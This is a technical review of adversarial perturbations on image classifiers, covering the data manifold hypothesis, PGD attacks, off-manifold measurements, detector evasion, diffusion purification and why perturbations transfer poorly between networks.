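# Off-manifold adversarial perturbations: transfer between models and removal by generative models

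## What do off-manifold, transfer and purification mean?

An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to an input to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For an image classifier, the attacker usually changes the brightness of many pixels slightly. A person looking at an altered photograph of a dog still sees a dog, but the classifier assigns it to another class.

Two claims about off-manifold perturbations recur in the literature. The first is that they transfer poorly, meaning that a perturbation computed on one model (the surrogate) often has little effect on a different model (the target). The second is that a defender can remove them by passing every input through a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic images, before classification. Researchers call this step purification, and the purifier is the generative model together with its sampling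 procedure. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of both claims. According to the paper, ordinary attacks produce fine, texture-like noise that exploits quirks of the surrogate's architecture, while low-frequency perturbations, which vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels, transfer better and are harder for a purifier to separate from the picture.

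The usual explanation for both transfer and purification is geometric. Natural images occupy only a thin subset of all possible pixel arrays, called the data manifold, and an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) called this a widely accepted theory in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, though they could point to only one earlier work with experimental support for it. Training data constrain a classifier's behaviour on the manifold but leave it largely to chance elsewhere, so a perturbation that exploits one model's behaviour off the manifold may not work on another. A generative model learns where the manifold lies, so it can move the image back onto it. *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes purification as projecting inputs onto the manifold of clean data.

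Whether a perturbation is off-manifold does not by itself determine whether it transfers or whether a purifier removes it. An off-manifold perturbation might still fool many models if they extrapolate alike. A purifier might remove a perturbation because it smooths away all kinds of fine detail, not because the perturbation is off-manifold.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier with parameters θ takes an image x, which is a list of values between 0 and 1, and outputs a score for each class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly those scores fit the correct label y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. An attacker leaves θ alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

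$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where δ is the perturbation and S is the set of changes open to the attacker. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each value in the image, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every value moves by the same small step α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then moves any value that is further from the original than S allows back to the limit. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the largest size S allows.

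PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated stronger perturbations could exist. The same formula also yields a defence called adversarial training, in which the model's developer runs the attack during training and adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

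### How large a change?

Most work measures the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget, written ε, is the largest size the attacker is allowed under the chosen norm.

Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, along with a separate l2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, it uses 4/255. Tests of transfer allow larger changes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability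 on Image Classification*, follow what they call common practice and allow 16/255 on ImageNet images, spread over ten steps of 1.6/255. That is four times the budget of the ImageNet defence tests, so results from the two kinds of test can't be compared directly.

A shift of 3% sounds negligible, but there are many values to shift. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If the attacker changes every one by 8/255, about 0.0314, the l2 length of the perturbation is

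$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74.$$

This is more than three times the l2 budget of 0.5, and the same length as a change that moves three of the values from 0 to 1. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values, shifting every value by 16/255 gives a length of about 24. The increase in loss also accumulates across values. To a first approximation, a sign step raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Thousands of tiny contributions all increase the loss, whereas the contributions from random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

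It is debatable whether such changes are too small to see. Croce and colleagues use budgets that should leave the true label unchanged, which is a weaker condition than invisibility. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the images that AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks, produces at that budget.

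### The data manifold and the two parts of a perturbation

A manifold is a smooth set that looks flat at close range. The Earth's surface, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call the hypothesis controversial but repeat two arguments for it from earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues. The first is that every image has close neighbours that can be reached by changing its contrast or brightness. The second is that pixels drawn at random almost never form a meaningful picture.

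The number of dimensions of a dataset can be estimated from the distances between its points. In a set of dimension d, the number of neighbours within a radius r of a point grows roughly as r to the power d, so d can be estimated from how fast that number grows with r. Pope and colleagues used this method to estimate that CIFAR-10 has 13 to 26 dimensions and ImageNet has 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they counted. They checked the method on synthetic images from a generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten.

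Other methods give different estimates. For CIFAR-10, *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) obtained estimates from 9 to about 32. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight estimators ranged from about 8 to 85 on images of the handwritten digit 1. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) reports dimensions that vary from class to class and concludes that several manifolds describe images better than one. It would therefore be unwise to rely on any particular figure. The gap between intrinsic and ambient dimension looks safer, since 32 is about 1% of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, and even the outlying estimate of 85 is only about a ninth of the digit's 784.

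Given a manifold, any perturbation splits into two parts. At the clean image x, the tangent directions are those in which one can move, for a very short distance, without leaving the manifold. Let the columns of a matrix M be d such directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Then

$$\delta = \underbrace{MM^{\top}\delta}_{\text{tangent}} + \underbrace{(I-MM^{\top})\delta}_{\text{perpendicular}}.$$

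Haldar and colleagues use these two projection matrices to separate on-manifold from off-manifold attacks. The perpendicular part of a perturbation is its off-manifold component. For a handwritten digit, a slight rotation or a thicker stroke is roughly a tangent change, and faint speckle on the blank background is a perpendicular one. Because the two parts are perpendicular to each other, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole perturbation.

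For comparison, the part of a random step that lies along the manifold accounts on average for a share d/D of the step's squared length, where D is the number of values in the image. For a 26-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, that share is 0.85%, so a random step of length 1.74 typically moves about 0.16 along the manifold and 1.73 away from it. Almost any pixel change that ignores the content of the picture is therefore off-manifold, including harmless noise, so being off-manifold is not enough to make a perturbation adversarial.

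The split has limits in practice. It uses a flat approximation at one point, so on a curved manifold a long step in a tangent direction also leaves the surface. Nobody knows M for real photographs. Stutz and colleagues, who found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold at nearly right angles, knew it exactly only for a set of letters they had generated themselves. For other data, they had to approximate it from neighbouring images or with a generative model.

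### The models, and how to count success

Much of the evidence on transfer involves two families of classifier, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image and, over many layers, combines local patterns such as edges into larger ones. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are common examples. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector. In its basic design, a mechanism called attention lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer onwards.

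Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, a type of generative model. Training adds Gaussian noise to an image over many small steps, following a schedule, and a network learns to predict that noise. To create an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, describe a defence that adds a limited amount of noise to the input and then runs the removal steps.

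The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the model errs, but papers differ in which images are included. Wang and colleagues divide the target's errors by the number of all adversarial examples, whereas Stutz and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a target gets 200 of 1,000 clean images wrong, an attack that changes no predictions scores 20% by the first method and zero by the second. Shaar and colleagues measured this kind of baseline, an average "success" rate of 10.2%, on images that they had compressed and reconstructed with a neural network but not attacked.

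Studies of defences report accuracy instead. Clean accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy more strictly, requiring a correct answer for every perturbation within the budget, which would take too much computation to check. Any real attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

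### The threat model

A threat model describes the attacker's goal and constraints. For transfer and purification, defining one involves four choices.

The one that matters most for purification is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) includes knowledge of any defences in that definition. In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's interior, and transfer is one way to attack under that handicap. A static attacker computes a perturbation against the classifier f and takes no account of the purifier. An adaptive attacker knows the purifier g and optimises through it:

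$$\max_{\delta \in S} \ \mathbb{E}_r\left[L\big(f(g_r(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\right].$$

The expectation is needed because most purifiers add random noise, r, and a perturbation fitted to one draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws; Lee and Kim used 20 draws for each of 200 PGD steps. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers because this kind of randomness makes robustness hard to measure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) considers a partly informed attacker, between the static and the adaptive, who optimises a perturbation through one purifier and tries it on others.

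Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which tells designers to assume that the enemy knows the algorithm and to keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers. Their position is hard to dispute for a defence that must withstand determined opponents.

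It fits less well when the perturbation comes before the purifier. If a company puts a purifier in front of its classifier, attackers can study the purifier and respond. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) deals with the opposite case, in which an image's owner adds a perturbation before publishing the image so that image-editing models will fail on it. Once the image is public, the owner can no longer change the perturbation, and anyone who wants to edit the image can then choose a purifier. Testing a purifier against a fixed perturbation is realistic in this case, unless the owner anticipated the purifier.

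Researchers must also choose how to bound the size of the change. A fixed l-infinity or l2 bound is easy to state and compare. Carlini and colleagues grant that it matches real threats imperfectly, but argue that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. Some attacks can exceed the bound. Shaar and colleagues, for instance, penalise changes beyond 16/255 but don't forbid them, which matters when comparing their success rates with those of attacks that never exceed the limit.

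Finally, attacks can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label to cause any misclassification. A targeted attack lowers the loss on a label the attacker has chosen, so that the model classifies a dog as, say, a teapot. Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones. A perturbation can make a second model err without making it output the chosen class, so the untargeted transfer rate can be high while the targeted rate is low.

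## Do small pixel perturbations leave the data manifold?

Ordinary attacks push images off the manifold, but so does random noise. A useful measurement therefore has to compare the attack with noise of the same length, and several of the best-known results are close to that baseline.

### Testing without knowing the manifold

Researchers don't know the true data manifold, so they work with substitutes. They can build a dataset with a program that draws every image from a few settings, such as the position and slant of a letter. These settings are coordinates on the manifold, so researchers can compute the distance from any image to it. Results from such a dataset may not carry over to photographs, which vary in far more ways.

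For real images, a learned generator can replace the program. For example, an autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. The set of all images the decoder can produce approximates the manifold. Because decoders simplify, real photographs may lie some distance from this approximate manifold, and some points on it may not resemble any real image.

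A local linear fit approximates the manifold near an image by the flat subspace through the image's nearest neighbours in the dataset, so it needs no generator. When data are sparse, those neighbours lie much further from the original image than the attacked version does, so the subspace can miss the manifold's curvature and include directions in which no real image varies.

Instead of measuring geometry, researchers can also check how much probability a generative model assigns to an image, or whether a detector can distinguish attacked images from clean ones. These scores respond to anything unusual, whether or not it relates to the manifold, and they can change when the researcher uses a different model.

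### Distances measured on letters and digits

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset called FONTS by drawing the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. They ran PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, almost ten times 8/255, and stopped each run as soon as the classifier's prediction changed. For each of 4,377 successful perturbations, they searched for the point on the manifold closest to the attacked image, keeping the typeface and letter fixed. The search nearly always returned the original image. The attacked image's distance from the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, so hardly any of the perturbation was along the manifold.

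EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters with no known generator. The 3,837 perturbations tested on it were also nearly perpendicular to a subspace fitted to 50 nearest neighbours.

Random noise would also have left the manifold. The search on FONTS had six free settings in an image of 784 pixels, so noise would typically have 99.6% of its length perpendicular to the manifold, or about 97% for the 50-dimensional fit. The experiment shows that the perturbations left the manifold, but not that attacks move off the manifold more than random noise would.

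Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such a preference. Suppose training has made the loss equally low everywhere on the manifold near x. A tiny step along any tangent direction v then leaves the loss unchanged, which means

$$v^{\top}\nabla_x L = 0,$$

and the gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. The premise is an idealisation, since a classifier that errs on some clean images doesn't have a flat loss along the manifold. PGD under the l-infinity norm also follows the sign of the gradient, and taking the sign changes the direction.

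Stutz and colleagues also looked for errors on the manifold. Their attack changed the latent code z rather than the pixels, using a small change ζ to maximise the loss L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), where dec is the decoder. They trained a separate generator for each class to preserve the true label. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, and were much harder to find than ordinary perturbations.

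Stutz and colleagues equate these on-manifold errors with ordinary generalisation errors. An image on the manifold is one that the data source could have produced, so misclassifying it is the kind of mistake that test error measures. To support this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. The success rate of on-manifold attacks fell as the test error fell, while the success rate of ordinary attacks on FONTS barely changed. Training on on-manifold examples also lowered the test error, most clearly when there were few training images.

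Equating test error with vulnerability to attack goes a little too far. Test error is the share of mistakes on randomly drawn images, whereas an attack searches the neighbourhood of each image for the worst case. A classifier could have a low test error and still have a mistake close to many images. The two quantities fell together in these experiments, though the link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the quality of their generator.

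### The dimpled manifold measurements

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explicitly compares adversarial perturbations with random directions. In the paper's model, training first pulls the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, close to the manifold and then dents it slightly around the training images. A short step perpendicular to the manifold is therefore enough to cross the boundary.

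They approximated the manifold with two autoencoders, one covering only planes and cars from CIFAR-10 and the other only goldfish and white sharks from ImageNet. They obtained the tangent directions by nudging each entry of an image's latent code and decoding the result. They then ran PGD under the l2 norm and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. For a random direction, this ratio is about √(n/k), where n is the number of pixel values and k is the number of manifold dimensions. A higher ratio means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold.

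| | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Manifold dimensions k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Ratio for a random direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Ratio for the attack | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| On-manifold part's share of the attack's effect | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of an on-manifold attack, relative to an unrestricted one | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |

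CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the perturbations were more perpendicular to the data manifold than random noise. On MNIST they were clearly less perpendicular than noise, which Shamir and colleagues attribute to the ease of the task, since even a linear classifier can tell these digits apart.

Shamir and colleagues also found that the on-manifold part alone accounted for only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the classifier's scores, and they conclude that networks rely mainly on off-manifold directions. This is right about the total change, but if the classifier is roughly linear over so short a distance and the perturbation follows its gradient, the on-manifold part's share of the change should equal its share of the perturbation's squared length. Calculated from the ratios in the table, that share is 7%, 3% and 3%, close to the measured values.

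The attack lengths support the same conclusion. Shamir and colleagues reran PGD, projecting every step either onto the approximate manifold or off it. Perturbations kept off the manifold were only 1 to 3% longer than unrestricted ones, whereas those kept on it were several times longer. If the classifier were equally sensitive in all directions, confining an attack to k of n dimensions would lengthen it by a factor of √(n/k), which is again 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5. The measured factors scatter around those values. So individual off-manifold directions are not consistently more dangerous than on-manifold ones, but there are 23 to 48 times as many of them.

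Errors in the autoencoders affect these figures. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, while the off-manifold perturbations averaged 0.305 in length. Their reported mean squared error implies a much smaller distance, about 0.55, but even that is longer than the perturbation. The tangent directions therefore come from a surface that is farther from the original image than the attacked image is.

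### Likelihoods and detectors

The one earlier work that Stutz and colleagues credited with experimental support for the off-manifold theory is a study of probabilities. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. This generative model predicts each pixel from the ones before it, row by row, and the product of the predictions is the probability of the whole image. To decide whether a new image is unusual, they counted how many of the N training images the model rated as no more probable than it. With T for that count, the p-value is

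$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

Clean test images gave p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Attacked images, with changes of up to 8/255, had systematically lower probabilities, although the PixelCNN used no information about the attack or the classifier. The difference was smaller for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier.

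An image's low probability is not enough to cause a classification error. Song and colleagues also tested random noise of the same maximum size as the attacks. The noise lowered the images' probability too, but the classifier still got 87% of them right, compared with 92% without noise and 0% under a PGD-like attack. This result weakens their explanation that attacked images fool classifiers because they lie in improbable regions with little training data. They attribute the tolerance of random noise to a bias that many neural networks share.

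The p-values also apply only to attacks that did not account for the PixelCNN. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later reported that an attack on the whole defence cut accuracy to 9% with nearly the same limit on perturbation size.

A newer version of the test uses diffusion models. In *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) used a diffusion model to turn 10,000 clean and 10,000 successfully attacked images step by step into noise and then back into images. They then trained a second network to tell the two groups of reconstructions apart. On held-out ImageNet images, its accuracy was 93.15% for PGD at 1/255, 99.75% for PGD at 8/255, and 88.85% for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

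This result is less compelling than Lorenz and colleagues claim as evidence that attacked images don't belong to the manifold the diffusion model has learned. A network trained on labelled examples can separate two groups by any consistent difference between them, and the experiment has no control group of images with harmless noise. Detection also doesn't require a diffusion model. In the same comparison, a detector that uses the frequency spectrum of images and of the classifier's internal activations reached 97.12% against AutoAttack on ImageNet, while the diffusion-based detector reached 95.75%.

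The detector's result on DiffAttack is especially hard to explain under the geometric reading. DiffAttack makes its changes in the latent space of a diffusion model, which should keep the image close to the model's manifold, yet the detector still caught it with 99.9% accuracy. The detector may have picked up traces of the image generation itself. It also did poorly on kinds of attack missing from its training data, as expected if it had learned the marks of particular attacks rather than distance from a manifold.

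### Off-manifold, high-frequency and low-likelihood

Off-manifold, high-frequency and low-likelihood are different properties, though descriptions of adversarial perturbations often treat them as one. High-frequency changes vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, and likelihood is a score that a particular generative model assigns to an image.

An off-manifold change need not be high-frequency. Adding 0.05 to every pixel is the smoothest change possible, since neighbouring pixels all change by the same amount. Yet if the dataset consists of handwritten digits on a perfectly black background, this change takes an image off the manifold, because it turns the background grey and no image in the dataset has a grey background. Stutz and colleagues likewise point out that altering constant background pixels gives an image with zero probability under the data distribution. The same perturbation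 can be on-manifold for another dataset. Adding 0.05 to every pixel of a photograph gives a slightly brighter photograph, which is still a natural image.

Conversely, a perturbation that alternates sharply from pixel to pixel can stay on the data manifold. Shifting a photograph of a finely striped shirt sideways by one pixel changes it in this way, and the result is still an ordinary photograph.

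The choice of norm also partly explains why many perturbations look like noise. In Shamir and colleagues' examples, PGD under the l2 norm produced perturbations that followed the outline of the object, while PGD under the l-infinity norm produced what looked like random speckle, because the sign step raises a negligible gradient in the background to the same size as a large one on the object. The measurements in the table above come from the l2 attack, so a perturbation can be almost entirely off-manifold without looking like noise.

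Likelihood doesn't reliably track either of the other two. A PixelCNN gives every pixel array some probability, including arrays that no camera would produce. Song and colleagues found that changes that raise an image's probability are much harder to detect with the model than changes that lower it. They also warn that a defence that searches for the most probable nearby image would, if allowed to change its inputs too much, turn them all into the single most probable image, and most would then be misclassified.

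### Attacks that stay near the manifold

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue that the off-manifold account is incomplete because attacks along the manifold succeed more often. They approximated such attacks in two ways. One changes the latent code of a generative model, much as Stutz and colleagues did. The other restricts the perturbation to the leading eigenvectors of the training images in a class, the directions in which those images vary most.

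The latent-code attack provides little evidence about normally trained classifiers. It left accuracy at 3.41% on CIFAR-10, lower than the 5.39% under ordinary PGD, but at 10.74% on MNIST, higher than the 3.92% under PGD. On ImageNet, accuracy was close to zero under both attacks (0.26% under the latent-code attack and 0.00% under PGD).

The gap was wide only for classifiers that were adversarially trained on ordinary PGD perturbations. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier kept 50.18% accuracy under PGD but 8.51% under the latent-code attack. However, Xiao and colleagues limit only the change to the code, not the change to the pixels, and they acknowledge that the resulting image can be far from the original. The comparison is therefore between a pixel-bounded attack that the classifier has trained on and an attack with no pixel bound that it has not trained on.

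The eigenvector attack is the fairer test because both versions obey the same l2 limit. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.14% clean accuracy, perturbations built from the top 500 eigenvectors reduced accuracy to 12%, and those from the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%. Perturbations that could use all 3,072 eigenvectors reduced it to 5.27%. Xiao and colleagues claim that the top eigenvectors also lower accuracy more on an adversarially trained classifier, but they report 66.43% accuracy for the top eigenvectors and 58.74% for the bottom ones, so either the claim or the reported figures must be a mistake.

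The span of the top 500 eigenvectors only loosely approximates the data manifold. Most estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension lie between about 10 and 30, and a flat 500-dimensional subspace contains many images that don't look like photographs. The leading eigenvectors of natural images are also smooth patterns, while the trailing ones are fine-grained, so the experiment compares low and high frequencies at least as much as it compares on-manifold and off-manifold directions.

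Even so, these results fit well with those of Shamir and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues compared equal numbers of high-variance and low-variance directions and found attacks somewhat more effective in the high-variance ones. Shamir and colleagues compared a small set of on-manifold directions with the far larger set of remaining directions, where attacks were more effective. Both outcomes make sense if a classifier is vulnerable in nearly all directions and an unrestricted attack uses whatever directions are available. Xiao and colleagues' theory for Gaussian data also predicts that unrestricted attacks concentrate on directions in which the data hardly vary.

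### Attackers who know the detector

Ordinary attacks don't penalise the optimiser for leaving the manifold, so measurements of them describe only that case. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, added such penalties. They tested each of ten published methods for detecting attacked images against an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knew it completely, and one who knew its design but not its trained parameters.

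For the attacker with full knowledge, they put the detector into the objective. Against a detector based on densities, for example, they minimised

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big),$$

where x′ is the attacked image, ℓ is low when the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class, ℓ₂ is low when the detector accepts the image, and c sets the balance between these aims and a short perturbation. All ten detectors failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

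Attackers could often evade detectors with only slightly larger perturbations. One network trained to detect adversarial MNIST digits caught 98.5% of them when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker also targeted the detector, every attack succeeded, and the average l2 length of the perturbations rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker without the detector's parameters trained a copy on separate data and still succeeded 98% of the time, though with longer perturbations. On CIFAR-10, evading a detector attached to the classifier's inner layers raised the length from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes remained invisible.

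Some apparent signatures of attacked images disappeared even when the attacker wasn't trying to hide them. Earlier researchers had found that attacked MNIST digits have unusually large components along the directions in which the data vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in clean digits and slightly positive in attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they detected no difference between clean and attacked images. They also showed that an attack on MNIST can succeed without changing the digits along the low-variance directions.

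Another detector estimated the density of training data around an image in the classifier's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images scored as more typical than their originals. This is consistent with the PixelCNN result because PixelCNN scores pixels, while this detector scores the classifier's internal features, which the attack manipulates directly. The term "low-likelihood" is therefore ambiguous unless the model used to measure likelihood is specified.

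Carlini and Wagner's attacks don't prove that undetected perturbations are on-manifold, because a perturbation can leave the manifold and still evade a detector. They do show that we can't infer how all attacks behave from ordinary ones. PGD and similar methods leave the manifold on every dataset where researchers have measured it, about as steeply as random noise does. Whether a perturbation has to leave the manifold to succeed depends on how large it is allowed to be. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold attacks needed an average l2 length of 1.87. That is nearly four times RobustBench's l2 limit of 0.5, but close to 1.74, the l2 length of a change of 8/255 in every value. A better model of the manifold could raise or lower the 1.87 figure.

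## Why would an off-manifold perturbation fail on another model?

The usual explanation for poor transfer is that a classifier's behaviour off the manifold is largely determined by chance. In the simplest mathematical model, training leaves a network's response to changes perpendicular to the manifold exactly as random initialisation set it, so two networks' responses are unrelated. Real networks differ from this model, mostly in ways that make their off-manifold responses more alike.

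### Weights that training never changes

Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. Its output for an image x is

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\sigma(w_i^{\top}x),$$

where σ, the ReLU function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The sign of N(x) gives the predicted class. Let n be the number of pixel values and k the dimension of the manifold, which in this model is a flat subspace through the origin. Before training, each entry of the weight vectors w_i is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/n.

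Gradient descent with step size η then changes each weight vector by

$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\sum_j c_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where the x_j are the training images. The number c_ij depends on the loss for image j, and it is zero if neuron i is inactive on that image. The change is a weighted sum of training images, so it lies in the same subspace as they do. The part of w_i perpendicular to the subspace, written ŵ_i, therefore keeps its initial random value however long training lasts. For an image x on the manifold, the perpendicular part of the output's gradient is

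$$g=\sum_{i\ \text{active on}\ x}u_i\,\hat w_i,$$

and the first-layer weights in it are all left over from initialisation.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse this network with the output weights u_i fixed at ±1/√m. They prove that, if a of the m neurons are active on x, the length of g is very likely to be at least

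$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{m}\cdot\frac{n-k}{2n}}.$$

With half the neurons active, n = 3,072 and k = 30, this is about 0.5. If the output for an image is 1 and the network responds linearly over the distance, a perpendicular step of length 2 would bring the output to zero. That step is short compared with the length of the image, which is about 55 if its values are around 1.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a short perturbation can change the predicted class, because neurons switch on and off as the input changes. Melamed and colleagues prove separately that such a perturbation exists perpendicular to the subspace, and that the same direction works for every image in the subspace, with only the sign and length varying. Their proof requires n − k to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²n), which allows only about eight hidden neurons for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. They describe this condition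 as a limitation of the proof technique, and their experiments suggest that the effect is broader. In three-layer networks trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, shrinking the first layer's initial weights made perpendicular attacks harder but hardly affected attacks within the subspace.

### How alike are two random leftovers?

Whether a neuron is active on x depends only on the part of w_i inside the subspace, which is independent of ŵ_i. The gradient g is therefore equally likely to point in any of the perpendicular directions. For two networks with independent initialisations, the cosine of the angle between their perpendicular gradients averages zero, and its typical size is

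$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-k}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{3042}}\approx 0.018.$$

A perpendicular step along one network's gradient changes a second network's output about 1.8% as much as it changes the first's, and is as likely to move that output toward the correct class as away from it. An attacker would need a step about 55 times as long to change the second network's output by the same amount.

This result requires the two initialisations to be independent, but many developers fine-tune a published network, and two classifiers that start from the same weights would share much of their response to perpendicular perturbations. The initial weights must also be isotropic, meaning that they have the same distribution in every perpendicular direction. This is true of Gaussian weights connected to every pixel, but not of a convolutional network.

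### What weight decay does to the leftovers

Weight decay, a common part of training, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets its strength. Since nothing in the data counteracts this in the perpendicular directions, Melamed and colleagues show that after T steps the leftovers have shrunk by

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T.$$

Suppose a developer trains on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes in batches of 128, or 78,200 steps, with the learning rate η held at 0.1 and weight decay λ at 0.0005. The leftover weights shrink to 2% of their initial length, so a perturbation that relied on them would have to be about 50 times longer to have the same effect. Their direction doesn't change, so the cosine between two networks' leftover weights stays near 0.018. If leftover weights were the main cause of vulnerability, ordinary weight decay would nearly eliminate it.

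In simulations by Haldar and colleagues, weight decay and small initial weights improved robustness only slightly. They also argue that, even without weight decay, the weights perpendicular to the data subspace become negligible by comparison if training runs long enough, because the weights inside the subspace keep growing while the perpendicular ones stay fixed. The weight vectors then point almost entirely along the data subspace.

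They attribute off-manifold vulnerability to the data instead. In their model, images form clusters, and each cluster has a small random offset that takes it slightly out of the common subspace. The network learns to use these offsets. Their off-manifold attack moves along

$$u_\perp=\sum_q y^{(q)}P\zeta^{(q)},$$

where ζ^(q) is the offset of cluster q, y^(q) is its label (+1 or −1) and P keeps only the perpendicular part. The initialisation does not appear in this formula. Two networks trained on the same clusters would be vulnerable in the same off-manifold direction, so a perturbation along it should transfer. An off-manifold perturbation can thus be specific to one network or common to many, depending on whether the response to it comes from the initialisation or from the data.

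In the model, vulnerability also depends on the dimension gap, n − k. If the offsets have a typical size that keeps the clusters distinguishable, the l-infinity change needed for an off-manifold attack falls roughly as one over the square root of the gap, while the l2 length levels off. Haldar and colleagues tested this by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds dimensions but no information. The l2 perturbation needed to fool the classifier then became shorter, down to a limit.

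They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels. The number of pixel values rose 25-fold while the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed near 30, and l-infinity attacks became more effective. This test is less convincing because the same l-infinity budget allows a perturbation with five times the l2 norm at the highest resolution as at the lowest.

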